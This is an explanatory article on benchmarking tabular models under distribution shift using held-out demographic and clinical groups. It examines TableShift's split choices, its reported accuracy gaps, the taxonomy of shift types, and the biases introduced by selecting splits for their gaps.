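# Held-out demographic and clinical groups as out-of-distribution tests for tabular models

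## What a held-out-group split is

Tabular data, such as census files, medical records and credit files, are arranged in rows and columns. Each row usually represents one person, hospital stay or loan, and each column holds one attribute, such as age, income or the answer to a survey question. In a prediction task, one column is the target, such as whether the person voted, and a model learns to predict it from the other columns. The standard models are ensembles of decision trees, built with software such as XGBoost and LightGBM, though researchers also use neural networks.

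Researchers normally test a model by splitting the rows at random. The model trains on most of the rows, and its accuracy on the rest estimates how well it will do on new rows from the same population. The estimate holds only for that population, so a model that does well on a random split can still do badly on people unlike those in its training data.

A held-out-group split tests how well a model performs on groups that were absent from its training data. The researcher picks one column, the splitting attribute, and uses its values to sort the rows into groups, or domains. The researcher then excludes one or more domains from training and evaluates the trained model on two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) set contains unseen rows from the training domains, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains rows from the held-out domains.

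### Three examples

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with one held-out-group split. The held-out groups can differ considerably from task to task.

In the voting task, the model predicts whether someone voted in a US presidential election. The data come from the American National Election Studies, which have interviewed Americans about their political opinions, media habits and voting since 1948. The held-out group is the South, which the TableShift documentation defines as 16 states, from Texas to Delaware, plus the District of Columbia. The model trains on 4,159 respondents from the rest of the country. The ID test set has another 520 respondents from outside the South, and the OOD test set has 2,772 southerners.

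The unemployment task uses data from the American Community Survey, a mandatory Census Bureau survey that goes to about 3.5 million households a year and covers education, work, income, disability and housing. The model trains on about 1.3 million working-age adults who have at least a high-school diploma or its equivalent. The held-out group is adults without that level of education.

The hypertension task uses the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks more than 400,000 adults a year about their health and health-related habits. The model predicts whether a person aged 50 or over has been diagnosed with high blood pressure. It trains on people whose body-mass index (weight divided by height squared) is in the underweight or normal range, and the held-out group is everyone classed as overweight or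 obese. That group makes up about 68% of the rows, so a held-out group can be a majority of the data.

### Notation and the shift gap

Each row is a triple (x, y, d), where x stands for the inputs, y for the target (1 for yes, 0 for no) and d for the domain. Gardner and colleagues use the same notation as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark made up mostly of image and text data. The rows of domain d follow a distribution P_d, and both the training data and the test data are mixtures of these distributions:

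P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d  and  P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The weights q are each domain's share of a mixture, and they sum to one. In the voting task, the South has weight 0 in the training mixture and weight 1 in the OOD test mixture.

The shift gap compares the accuracy of one fixed model f on the two test sets:

shift gap = accuracy of f on the OOD test set − accuracy of f on the ID test set

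A negative number means a drop in accuracy. Both accuracies come from rows the model did not see in training. If the comparison used the training rows, overfitting would account for part of the gap.

On the hypertension split, Gardner and colleagues' LightGBM model correctly classifies 67.8% of the ID test rows and 63.4% of the OOD test rows, a gap of −4.4 percentage points. Their XGBoost model is almost as accurate on the ID rows (67.1%) but correctly classifies only 58.8% of the OOD rows, a gap of −8.3 points, so the gap depends on the model as well as the split. The benchmark's main figure for each task is the gap of the tuned tree model with the best validation accuracy, which is −4.36 points for hypertension, −2.58 for voting and −1.28 for unemployment. The voting figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, largely because the ID test set is small, so it is weak evidence of a drop.

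### Three kinds of shift

A gap shows that the model does worse on the held-out group. To ask why, researchers look at how the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, p(x, y), differs between the groups. The vocabulary for these differences has long been untidy. When Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reviewed the literature, they found papers that used the same term for opposite things, and they proposed strict definitions that fix what changes and what stays the same:

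- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same.
- **Label shift** (their term is "prior probability shift"): the base rate, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same.
- **Y|X shift**, or concept shift: p(y|x) changes. In the strict version p(x) stays the same.

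In an invented example, the hypertension survey records a single input, whether the person is over 65. Half the people in the training group are over 65. Of these, 60% have hypertension, compared with 20% of the younger half, so the base rate is 40%. The best rule for this group is to predict hypertension for everyone over 65 and nobody else. It is right for 60% of the older people and 80% of the younger ones, or 70% overall. We can now apply the same rule to three possible held-out groups, each with a base rate of 52%.

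| | Share over 65 | Hypertension, over 65 | Hypertension, 65 or under | Base rate | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Held-out group, covariate shift | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 64% |
| Held-out group, label shift | 55% | 71% | 29% | 52% | 71% |
| Held-out group, Y\|X shift | 50% | 72% | 32% | 52% | 70% |

Under covariate shift, the held-out group is older, and accuracy falls by six points because the rule makes more mistakes on older people. Under label shift, hypertension is more common, but the age mix is unchanged both among people who have it (75% are over 65) and among people who don't (a third are). Accuracy rises by one point. Under Y|X shift, the ages match the training group, but hypertension is 12 points more common at every age, perhaps because of a difference in diet that the survey did not record. The extra correct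 predictions among older people offset the extra errors among younger people, so overall accuracy stays the same. A shift gap of zero therefore does not prove that the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged.

Unrecorded causes like diet are the main reason to expect Y|X shift in tables. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that in image recognition, people label a picture by looking at it, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. A table's columns seldom contain that much information. For instance, how common a disease is may depend on lifestyle or social conditions that no column records and that vary between groups. Y|X shift can also occur when the meaning of the label changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts news into local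 and world news, where the same article changes class if the newspaper is in a different place.

### Why the three do not add up

It is tempting to treat the three kinds as ingredients, so that a held-out group might differ by so much covariate shift plus so much label shift plus so much Y|X shift. The arithmetic does not allow this, because the base rate is an average of p(y|x) over the inputs:

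p(y) = Σ_x p(y|x) · p(x)

For the covariate-shift row of the table, the base rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Together, p(x) and p(y|x) determine the base rate, so it can change only if at least one of them does.

Strict label shift also changes p(x) and p(y|x). In the table, only the proportion of people with hypertension was changed by design, but the share of people over 65 rises from 50% to 55%, and the rate of hypertension rises in both age bands. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain why in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. The joint distribution can be written as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), so changing p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed will normally alter both p(y|x) and p(x). They also describe a case that counts as both covariate shift and label shift. If the inputs separate the two classes perfectly, a change in the class proportions leaves both p(y|x) and p(x|y)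 unchanged.

Applying the shifts one after the other does not give a unique breakdown either. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) shows that any change produced by a sequence of covariate and label shifts can be described as label shift followed by covariate shift, or the other way round. Dividing a difference between groups into covariate shift and label shift therefore requires choosing a convention first.

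Real groups rarely fit one strict definition of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where p(x) and p(y|x) both change because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, write that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of all three kinds. That is surely the better starting assumption for groups of people. Southerners differ from other Americans in their answers to the election survey, and we have no reason to expect a southerner and a northerner with identical answers to be equally likely to vote.

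In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues call any change in p(y) "label shift", whether or not p(x|y) stays fixed, and note in a footnote that this is a slight abuse of the term. Their label-shift figures therefore measure only differences in base rates.

### Absent groups and rare groups

A group can be missing from the training data or present only in small numbers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention both as results of biased data collection. For example, a survey may reach too few people, or none, from a hard-to-interview population such as prisoners.

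Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalization from subpopulation shift. In domain generalization, the test domains do not occur in training, and the usual aim is a low average error on them. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions, and the usual aim is a low error on the worst-performing domain. They accept that the distinction can be unclear when a domain is very rare in training.

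If 1% of the training rows came from adults without a high-school-level education, a training method could give those rows extra weight. A held-out-group split removes all such rows from training, so the model has to rely on whatever carries over from better-educated adults.

By these definitions, all three TableShift examples are domain generalization, because the held-out group has weight zero in training. But Gardner and colleagues describe the education and body-mass splits as subpopulation shift. They also reserve the term "domain generalization" for tasks with at least two training domains, because some training methods need to compare several domains. The voting and unemployment tasks meet this requirement, but the hypertension task, which has only one training domain, does not.

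### Where the splits come from

For many years, research on how models treat different groups of people usually used Adult, an extract of 48,842 rows from the Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset, and showed how much results on Adult depend on that income threshold. A standard model was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, mostly because so few people in either group earned more than $50,000 that "no" was nearly always the right answer.

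Their replacement, Folktables, offers five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. Each task has 255 versions, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. This makes it easy to train a model on one state and test it on the others. When Ding and colleagues did this for income, accuracy could rise or fall, and they called the results unpredictable.

Benchmarks with held-out domains appeared at about the same time. WILDS collected ten datasets split by domains such as hospital, wildlife camera and country. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) included an early tabular example, in which the groups were climates rather than people. Its models trained on weather records from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the final test used snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. A single model's accuracy at predicting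 the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% to 44.5%. Place and season changed together, so this result cannot separate their effects.

TableShift followed in 2023 and admitted only splits on which well-tuned models lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift testbed the same year from census and traffic data. It mainly compares states, cities and years, and they traced most of the large drops they found to Y|X shift. Folktables is still used as a source of ready-made shifts. *ShapShift* (2026), which studies how to explain changes in a model's predictions, uses 50 pairs drawn at random from the 32,385 possible pairings of Folktables' state-and-year datasets. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) also takes its source and target groups from the states and years of the Folktables income task.

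## How the groups are chosen and the data divided

Gardner and colleagues built all 15 TableShift tasks in much the same way. They chose a dataset and a target, filtered the rows, picked a splitting attribute and a held-out group, and then divided the rows into training, tuning and test sets. Each of these choices can change the size of the shift gap. They kept only splits on which their models lost accuracy, so the choice of held-out group depended on the gap.

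### Choosing an attribute and a group

The data are filtered first, so a performance gap applies only to the narrower population that remains. The food stamps task, for example, includes only low-income adults aged 18 to 62 who live in a household with at least one child. The two intensive-care tasks include only each patient's first stay, and only if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days.

The splitting attribute can be any column that sorts the remaining rows into groups. In TableShift it is often a personal characteristic, such as race or disability, but it can be an administrative category, such as type of health insurance. A row does not always stand for a person. In the college task each row is a college's record, and in the tutoring task each row is an answer that a school pupil gave in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system.

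Tasks that split data by the same attribute can hold out different groups. The food stamps and income tasks both divide the American Community Survey into ten census regions, counting Puerto Rico as one. The food stamps task holds out East South Central, a group of southern states, while the income task holds out New England. The two intensive-care tasks use the same records from a Boston hospital and split them by insurance type. One holds out patients on Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65), and the other holds out patients on Medicare or Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes).

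In all of these tasks, every group that is not held out stays in the training data. Liu and colleagues' WhyShift testbed instead pairs one source domain with one target domain.

The table below gives the splits and the published gaps, in percentage points, for the tree model with the better validation accuracy.

| What the model predicts | Splitting attribute | Held-out group | Training domains | Gap | Standard error |
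|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | 10 schools | Several | −34.49 | 1.1 |
| College has a low completion rate | Institution type | Eight types, including seminaries and art schools | Several | −11.16 | 1.0 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Insurance type | Medicare and Medicaid | Several | −6.30 | 0.8 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Admission source | Emergency room | Several | −5.94 | 0.2 |
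| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | Several | −4.48 | 0.1 |
| Intensive-care stay exceeds 3 days | Insurance type | Medicare | Several | −3.39 | 1.5 |
| Voted in presidential election | Region | South | Several | −2.58 | 1.6 |
| Received food stamps | Region | East South Central | Several | −2.39 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment | Education | No high-school diploma or equivalent | Several | −1.28 | 0.1 |
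| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | New England | Several | −1.25 | 0.2 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | Outside risk estimate | 63 or below | One | −22.58 | 2.9 |
| Has public health insurance | Disability | People with disabilities | One | −14.46 | 0.1 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | Time in intensive care | More than 47 hours | One | −6.05 | 0.1 |
| High level of lead in child's blood | Poverty-income ratio | 1.3 or below | One | −5.12 | 0.5 |
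| Hypertension diagnosis | Body-mass index | Overweight or obese | One | −4.36 | 0.3 |

### Cut-offs on continuous attributes

Three tasks split the data at a cut-off on a numeric variable. In the lead task, that variable is the poverty-income ratio, which is a family's annual income divided by the federal poverty guideline for that year. Gardner and colleagues set the cut-off at 1.3, an income 30% above the guideline, because the survey that supplies the data uses 1.3 as the top of its lowest income category.

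The home-equity task divides borrowers by a risk estimate from an outside company. The cut-off of 63 comes from the winning model in a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO on the same data. In the paper, borrowers who score exactly 63 belong to neither group, but the TableShift documentation puts them in the held-out group.

For sepsis, Gardner and colleagues set the cutoff at 47 hours in intensive care, which they describe as the 80th percentile of the data. This does not match their row counts, because the held-out group contains only 9.6% of the rows, while about 20% should lie above the 80th percentile.

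A group on one side of a cut-off is less distinct than a group such as "emergency-room admissions". Families with ratios of 1.29 and 1.31 live in nearly the same circumstances, so there is no reason to expect a model to do much worse on one than the other. The held-out group also includes families with almost no income, and the gap is an average over the whole group. A different cut-off would change both the training data and the held-out group, but the benchmark has results for only one cut-off per task. The education and body-mass splits raise the same issue because they divide ordered categories.

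Another complication is that the same patients may appear on both sides of the sepsis split. The data contain about 1.55 million rows from roughly 60,000 patients, because each row covers one hour of a patient's stay. The description suggests that the cut-off applies to the hours a patient has spent in intensive care so far. If so, someone who stays four days has rows on both sides, and the split tests the model on a later stage of care, partly for the same patients, rather than on a separate group of people.

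### One training domain or several

When a splitting attribute has only two values, holding one out leaves a single training domain. Gardner and colleagues count five such tasks. In the other ten, the training rows come from several domains, such as the nine remaining census regions or the 20 hospital admission sources other than the emergency room.

Having several training domains matters mainly for domain generalization methods, which need at least two. Some of these methods penalize a model whose error differs between training domains. With several domains, a researcher can also hold out each training domain in turn to see how much accuracy usually varies between groups, before looking at the group reserved for testing.

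The number of domains depends partly on how the researcher labels them. The hypertension task trains on people in two body-mass categories, underweight and normal weight, but the benchmark treats them as one domain. The diabetes task's description lists non-Hispanic white people as the only training group, yet Gardner and colleagues count it among the tasks with several domains, without explaining why, and report results for domain generalization methods, which need at least two. These methods were impractical for the tutoring task, which has about 700 training schools, so only nine of the ten eligible tasks have results for them.

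### Dividing the rows

The published row counts have the same proportions in every task. Of the rows from the training domains, 80% go to the training set, 10% to the validation set and 10% to the ID test set. Of the rows from the held-out group, 10% go to an OOD validation set and 90% to the OOD test set. The benchmark's code repository, mlfoundations' *TableShift* (2023), provides these five sets for every task. Gui, Li and colleagues' *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph data, uses the same five sets.

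| Task | Training rows | ID test rows | OOD test rows | Held-out share of all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 2,132,526 | 266,566 | 1,906 | 0.1% |
| College completion | 98,556 | 12,320 | 1,352 | 1% |
| Intensive-care mortality | 7,116 | 890 | 13,544 | 63% |
| Hospital readmission | 34,288 | 4,287 | 50,968 | 57% |
| Diabetes | 969,229 | 121,154 | 209,375 | 16% |
| Intensive-care length of stay | 8,634 | 1,080 | 11,835 | 55% |
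| Voting | 4,159 | 520 | 2,772 | 37% |
| Food stamps | 629,018 | 78,628 | 48,878 | 6% |
| Unemployment | 1,290,914 | 161,365 | 163,611 | 10% |
| Income | 1,264,123 | 158,016 | 75,911 | 5% |
| Home-equity credit | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 | 73% |
| Public health insurance | 4,006,249 | 500,782 | 817,877 | 15% |
| Sepsis | 1,122,299 | 140,288 | 134,402 | 10% |
| Childhood lead | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 | 46% |
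| Hypertension | 216,411 | 27,052 | 518,622 | 68% |

In five tasks, the held-out group is larger than all the training domains combined, which can leave little data to learn from. For example, the home-equity data have 10,459 rows, but the model trains on only 2,220.

Every model has hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model. They trained the model with each combination on the training set, kept the version with the highest accuracy on the in-distribution (ID) validation set, and measured its accuracy on both test sets.

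Model settings were tuned on in-distribution (ID) validation data, without using the out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set. The developer is assumed to know nothing about the held-out group and to have no rows from it, even unlabelled ones. Tuning on the OOD validation rows would break that assumption, because they come from the same group as the OOD test rows. Other benchmarks often tune on a third group, different from both the training and the test groups, which can favour settings that carry over better. With ID tuning, part of a gap between ID and OOD performance may come from settings that suit the training groups especially well.

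Small validation sets also make the choice between models unreliable. The published home-equity gap of −22.58 points matches LightGBM, which correctly classified 64.7% of the ID test rows. XGBoost correctly classified 74.5% of the same rows, but LightGBM must have scored higher on the 278 validation rows if the stated procedure was followed. Selecting XGBoost would have changed the published gap to about −31 points.

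**Standard errors.** If the rows are independent, the standard error of a gap depends on the two accuracies, a, and the sizes of the two test sets, n:

standard error = √[ a_ID(1 − a_ID)/n_ID + a_OOD(1 − a_OOD)/n_OOD ]

For the voting task, LightGBM's accuracy is 88.1% on 520 rows and 85.5% on 2,772 rows, so the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. The gap of −2.58 points is 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.7 to +0.5. Gardner and colleagues list a statistically significant gap among their entry criteria, but the voting task's gap is not significant at the usual 5% level. The other 14 gaps are all more than two standard errors from zero.

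The formula reproduces 14 of the 15 published standard errors. For hospital readmission, it gives 0.8 points, but the published figure is 0.2. The larger figure fits the confidence interval that Gardner and colleagues report for accuracy on the ID test set. Even with that figure, the readmission gap is more than seven standard errors from zero, so the discrepancy does not affect whether the split meets the criterion.

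A more serious problem is that rows are often not independent. The 1,906 OOD test rows in the tutoring task come from only ten schools, and pupils at the same school share teachers and coursework. Ten other schools might give quite a different result, and a standard error of 1.1 points does not include this variation between schools.

The row counts also suggest that the split between training and ID test sets ignored which pupil gave each answer. The tutoring data divide into 80%, 10% and 10% almost to the row, which would rarely happen if each pupil's answers were kept together. The ID test set therefore probably includes answers from pupils who also appear in the training set, while the pupils at the held-out schools are new to the model. Some of the 34-point drop may come from testing on new pupils, which would lower accuracy even within the training schools.

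The same concern applies to the sepsis task, where one patient has many hourly rows, and to the college task, where the records go back to 1996 and one college can appear many times. It doesn't apply to the intensive-care tasks, which use one stay per patient.

### Whether the splitting column stays among the features

After dividing the rows, a researcher can keep the column used to split them as a model input or remove it. Gardner and colleagues do not say which they did, and their descriptions give evidence for both. They list race among the predictors for diabetes and say the readmission task uses all the features in the original dataset. But they also describe the splitting attribute as extra information that domain generalization methods require, which suggests that they store it separately. The mlfoundations README shows that the data loader returns features and labels separately,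 but it doesn't list the feature columns.

Keeping the column that defines the held-out group could change the performance gap. If the disability column stays in the public insurance task, its value is "no" in every training row. A decision tree cannot split on a column that never varies, so it will treat a disabled person exactly like a non-disabled person with the same other answers. A neural network gives each input a weight, but the training data provide no information about the weight for a column that is always 0. When the value becomes 1 in the held-out group, that weight can move the prediction in either direction.

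Continuous attributes cause a different problem. If the poverty-income ratio is kept as a feature, a tree can only split on it above 1.3, so it treats the poorest families like the training families just above that cutoff. A linear model would instead extend the trend it found among better-off families. Either could be wrong, and the difference between the two models' performance gaps would partly reflect how they handle this one column.

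Removing the column avoids these effects, but other columns may still contain much of the same information. For instance, household income predicts the poverty-income ratio well.

The choice of whether to include the disability column also affects how to describe the shift, even though the people and their outcomes stay the same. If disability is an input, no held-out row matches any training row on every input, so the training data contain no direct evidence of p(y|x) for the held-out group. If the researcher removes the column, a disabled and a non-disabled person can have identical inputs, and any difference in their chances of having public insurance counts as Y|X shift.

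### The selection rule

Gardner and colleagues set several formal criteria for a TableShift task. The data must be real and publicly available, with at least 1,000 rows, at least three features and a mixture of feature types. The target must have two possible values. Finally, well-tuned tree models must show a shift gap. An appendix explains how they looked for splits that met this last criterion:

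1. If a task had a known split that resembled a real situation and seemed likely to produce a gap, they tried it first. They kept it if tuned LightGBM and XGBoost models showed a gap of at least 1%.
2. If there was no clear split, or several values seemed equally plausible, they used the research literature to find an attribute likely to shift in practice.
3. They then held out each value of that attribute in turn, trained on the rest, and kept the value or values with the largest gap for the tree models.
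4. They repeated the search until they found a split that was both realistic and produced a gap.

The sepsis task is the clearest case of the rule changing a benchmark. The data come from two hospitals, and Gardner and colleagues first tried training on one and testing on the other, but found no gap for tuned models. They split by time in intensive care instead, which gave a gap of −6.05 points. A third hospital took part in the competition that produced the data, but its records are not public.

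For hospital readmission, they tried various admission sources before choosing the emergency room. They don't report the gaps for the other sources, how many splits they tried for the remaining tasks, or which of those tasks went through a search. They mention food stamps as a case where any region might be equally plausible. The food stamps and income tasks hold out different regions, which is consistent with a search for the largest gap but doesn't prove there was one.

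They leave their reason for requiring a gap mostly implicit. They describe distribution-shift benchmarks as tools for measuring performance gaps and tracking progress toward closing them. A split with no gap is of little use for this, because no method can show an improvement on it. The aim is more explicit in the mlfoundations README, where an example that trains a model and prints its two accuracies is followed by the line "Now, please close that domain gap!"

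This is a reasonable way to build a set of hard problems. It does, however, limit what the gaps can tell us.

### What the selection rule does to the gaps

TableShift includes only tasks with a performance drop, so its 15 tasks cannot show how often models fail on new groups or how badly they fail on average. The mean gap is −8.4 points and the median is −5.1, but neither estimates the drop a developer should expect when a model is applied to a new group. The sepsis result from the two hospitals would have pulled the average toward zero, but Gardner and colleagues replaced that split with one that had a larger drop. They also looked for tasks with a variety of gap sizes, so selection also partly determined the range.

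Choosing the largest of several measured gaps also exaggerates its size. Suppose a tree model loses exactly 3 points in each of ten regions, and each measured gap has an independent error with a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the voting task. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard errors, or 2.5 points. A researcher who keeps the worst region would therefore report, on average, a drop of about 5.5 points instead of 3. Measuring the gap again on fresh test rows from the chosen region would remove this bias, but Gardner and colleagues do not describe setting any aside for that purpose.

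The bias from random error is probably small for most of TableShift. With a standard error of 0.2 points, as in the food stamps and income tasks, the same calculation gives an exaggeration of about 0.3 points. Larger samples do not solve the other problem, that some groups really are harder than others. If a model loses 6 points on emergency-room patients and 1 point on most other patients, the 6-point gap does not represent admission sources in general, even if it is measured perfectly.

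The rule may also put tree models at a disadvantage in later comparisons. In the example with ten regions, suppose that a neural network also loses exactly 3 points everywhere. The researcher picks the region where the tree's measured result was worst. Some of the bad luck in that result will affect the network too, because both models are tested on the same rows, but some will be specific to the tree. The network will then look more robust even though the two are equally robust. Real weaknesses bias the comparison in the same way, because a search based on tree models will tend to find groups that trees handle badly and overlook groups that only neural networks handle badly.

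Hospital readmission is the only task for which Gardner and colleagues explicitly report a search over held-out values, so it is the best place to look for this effect. They used LightGBM and XGBoost in the search. LightGBM fell from 65.8% on the ID test set to 59.8% on the OOD test set, and XGBoost fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. CatBoost, a third tree model that had no role in the selection rule, fell from 65.9% to 61.8%, and NODE, a neural network, fell from 65.9% to 62.4%. In the mlfoundations example, a standard, untuned gradient-boosting model fell from 65.5% to 61.9%.

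One would expect these figures if the search had favoured a group on which LightGBM and XGBoost did unusually badly. They are not conclusive, because two other neural networks, ResNet and TabTransformer, lost 5.8 and 7.7 points. A better test would be to repeat the search with neural networks instead of tree models and check whether it picks the same admission source.

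## The reasons given for holding out a group

A held-out-group split is useful to a developer only if it resembles something that could happen to the developer's model. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide for medical studies, states that "there is no external validity per se". Whether a result carries over can be judged only for stated conditions.

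Gardner and colleagues describe specific scenarios to explain the held-out group in nine of the 15 TableShift tasks. The four kinds of scenario are data collection that missed some people, use of a model in a new place, a difference in policy, and use of a model outside the conditions it was trained on. For the other six tasks, they give only a general motive or no reason.

### People missed by data collection

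Four splits imitate a survey or study that failed to reach a group. For disability, Gardner and colleagues note that some people cannot easily respond by internet, mail, telephone or in-person interview, the four methods the American Community Survey uses. For race, they cite research showing that health studies have recruited mostly white people and therefore concentrated on risk factors that affect white people. For poverty, they argue that poor families are less likely to join studies that require a visit for a blood test. For education, they imagine a survey that systematically excludes adults without a high-school education, but don't say why it would.

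All of these people are in the data, because a benchmark can only test a model on people who were recorded. The surveys include about 909,000 people with disabilities, 233,000 people outside the non-Hispanic white group, 182,000 adults without a high-school-level education and 12,700 children from poor families.

The reason given for holding out a group fits the childhood lead task worst. Poor families are held out because in-person exams and blood draws are supposed to deter them from taking part. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which supplies the task's data, uses both, yet nearly half the children in the data come from poor families.

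The diabetes data do underrepresent people of races and ethnicities other than non-Hispanic white. They make up about two in five Americans but only 16% of the rows, though some of the difference may come from incomplete records that Gardner and colleagues dropped. Even so, a model trained on the full survey would have well over 100,000 examples from these groups.

Medical data sets, too, often contain few members of a group rather than none. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a test of a cirrhosis model on 28,670 US veterans, of whom 96% were men and roughly 1,100 were women. In *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, a study of intensive-care patients with sepsis, only 328 of 722 eligible patients at the test hospital had complete enough records for the main analysis. These patients were younger, more severely ill and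 more intensively tested than the excluded patients. The selection changed the mix of patients in several ways at once, unlike deleting everyone with one value in one column.

Eligibility rules can remove a group from a dataset entirely. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (De Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 studies of patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm. About 20% of the patients arrived in poor clinical condition, but one trial of 1,000 patients had none. Low response rates would be unlikely to produce a zero in a sample that large, but an entry criterion would. A held-out-group split therefore imitates an eligibility rule better than it imitates survey nonresponse.

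Another problem with the survey explanation is that the disabled people in the test set all responded to the survey. Anyone who could not respond by any of the four methods is missing from the test set too, so the published gap of −14.46 points is not direct evidence about the people who prompted the concern.

### Use in a new place

The most natural scenario of this kind is in the tutoring split, where a school starts using the ASSISTments system. New schools have no past data, so removing every row from the held-out schools is realistic.

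The ten schools have unusually few recorded answers, though. They have about 2,100 in total, or roughly 210 each, while the 700 or so training schools average about 3,800. Perhaps they had only just joined, which would suit the scenario well, or had tried the system and given it up. Gardner and colleagues don't explain how they chose these schools.

For the food stamps task, they suggest a local study whose model is later applied elsewhere. Such a study would train a model on one region and apply it to the other nine, but the benchmark trains on nine regions and tests on the tenth. The one-to-one pairings of states in Liu and colleagues' WhyShift testbed are closer to the suggested scenario.

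The voting split is supposed to resemble polling during the presidential primaries, when states vote over several weeks and analysts use results from one place to predict another. But the model predicts whether people voted in the presidential election, which the whole country holds at once. The South doesn't vote last in the primaries either, since South Carolina is usually among the first states. The split better fits the more general reason that a pollster has data from one part of the country and wants to know about another.

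### A difference in policy

Gardner and colleagues offer a second reason for the food stamps split. States run their own food stamp programs, so two people with the same income and kind of family may have different chances of receiving help depending on where they live. On this view, testing a model on a new region resembles testing it after a change in policy.

However, the split is by census region, and each region contains several states. East South Central consists of Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, which run four separate programs, and the training regions contain dozens more. The training data therefore already covers a wide range of state policies, and the held-out region doesn't represent a single new policy.

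Those four states also differ from the rest of the country in ways other than policy. Training on one state before it changed its rules and testing on the same state afterwards would better imitate a policy change. This kind of split was possible because the American Community Survey records the state and comes out every year.

The case for a policy difference is arguably stronger for the disability split, although Gardner and colleagues don't make it. US rules allow some disabled people to join Medicare before age 65, so disability can directly change whether someone qualifies for public insurance.

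### Use beyond the conditions of training

The sepsis task simulates a hospital that collected data for the first two days of intensive care and then used its model on patients who stayed longer. This scenario justifies excluding all later hours from the training data, because a study that stops at 47 hours has no data from hour 48. It also justifies letting the same patient appear on both sides of the split, which would be a flaw if the aim were to test the model on new patients.

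The reason and the split agree well except in one detail. The model predicts whether sepsis will begin within the next six hours, so the correct label for a patient at hour 45 depends on what happens up to hour 51. Researchers whose study really stopped at 47 hours could not label their last few hours of data. This affects a small part of the training set.

The reason given for the hospital readmission holdout is less convincing. Gardner and colleagues suggest that holding out emergency room patients would match a hospital that starts to receive patients from a new source, or one that couldn't collect data on emergency patients. But 57% of the patients in these records came through the emergency room, and a hospital is unlikely to build a readmission model without any data on its most common route of admission.

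### Splits with no matching scenario

Gardner and colleagues justify the home-equity split by citing the "credit gap", the tendency of Black and Hispanic Americans to have lower credit scores because of differences in income, savings and debt. That reason would fit a split by race, but the task divides borrowers by an outside company's risk estimate. The data contain no information on race, so nobody can check whether the low-scoring group includes more Black or Hispanic borrowers, or whether the model does worse on them. The held-out group also makes up 73% of all borrowers, far too many to stand in for a minority.

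A better reason for this split is that it resembles a problem lenders face. Lenders learn whether people repay only by lending to them, and they mostly lend to people with good scores. A lender that wanted to accept riskier applicants would therefore have to rely on a model trained on safer ones.

For hypertension, Gardner and colleagues write only that the split simulates a target population with a higher body-mass index than the training population, which describes the split without giving a reason for it. A health survey seems unlikely to recruit only underweight and normal-weight people aged 50 or over, who are less than a third of the people in the data. The task can still show how a model extrapolates from thinner people to heavier ones, but its performance gap doesn't estimate the effect of any familiar mistake in data collection.

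The splits for the remaining four tasks have even less support. No reason is given for splitting the two intensive-care tasks by insurance type. The reason given for the income split is that income patterns vary in many ways, and for the college split, that it measures robustness across types of institution.

### How clinical researchers test models on new groups

Medical researchers have long tested prediction models on patients unlike those used to build them. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999), in *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, separated two requirements. A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately for new patients from the same population, and transportable if it does so for patients from "a different but plausibly related population". An ID test set measures reproducibility, and an OOD test set is an attempt to measure transportability.

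Justice and colleagues observed that researchers had commonly established a model's accuracy in only one historical period, place, method of study, range of disease or length of follow-up. Each of these limits suggests a test. Debray (2015) describes tests on groups ranging from later patients at the same hospital to patients in another hospital, region or country.

From that list, TableShift covers place well, and its sepsis task comes close to testing longer follow-up, but none of its 15 tasks holds out a later period. This is surprising for the voting task, since Gardner and colleagues say that turnout is hard to predict partly because politics and the population change in the four years between elections. Their data go back to 1948, so they could have trained on earlier elections and tested on a later one.

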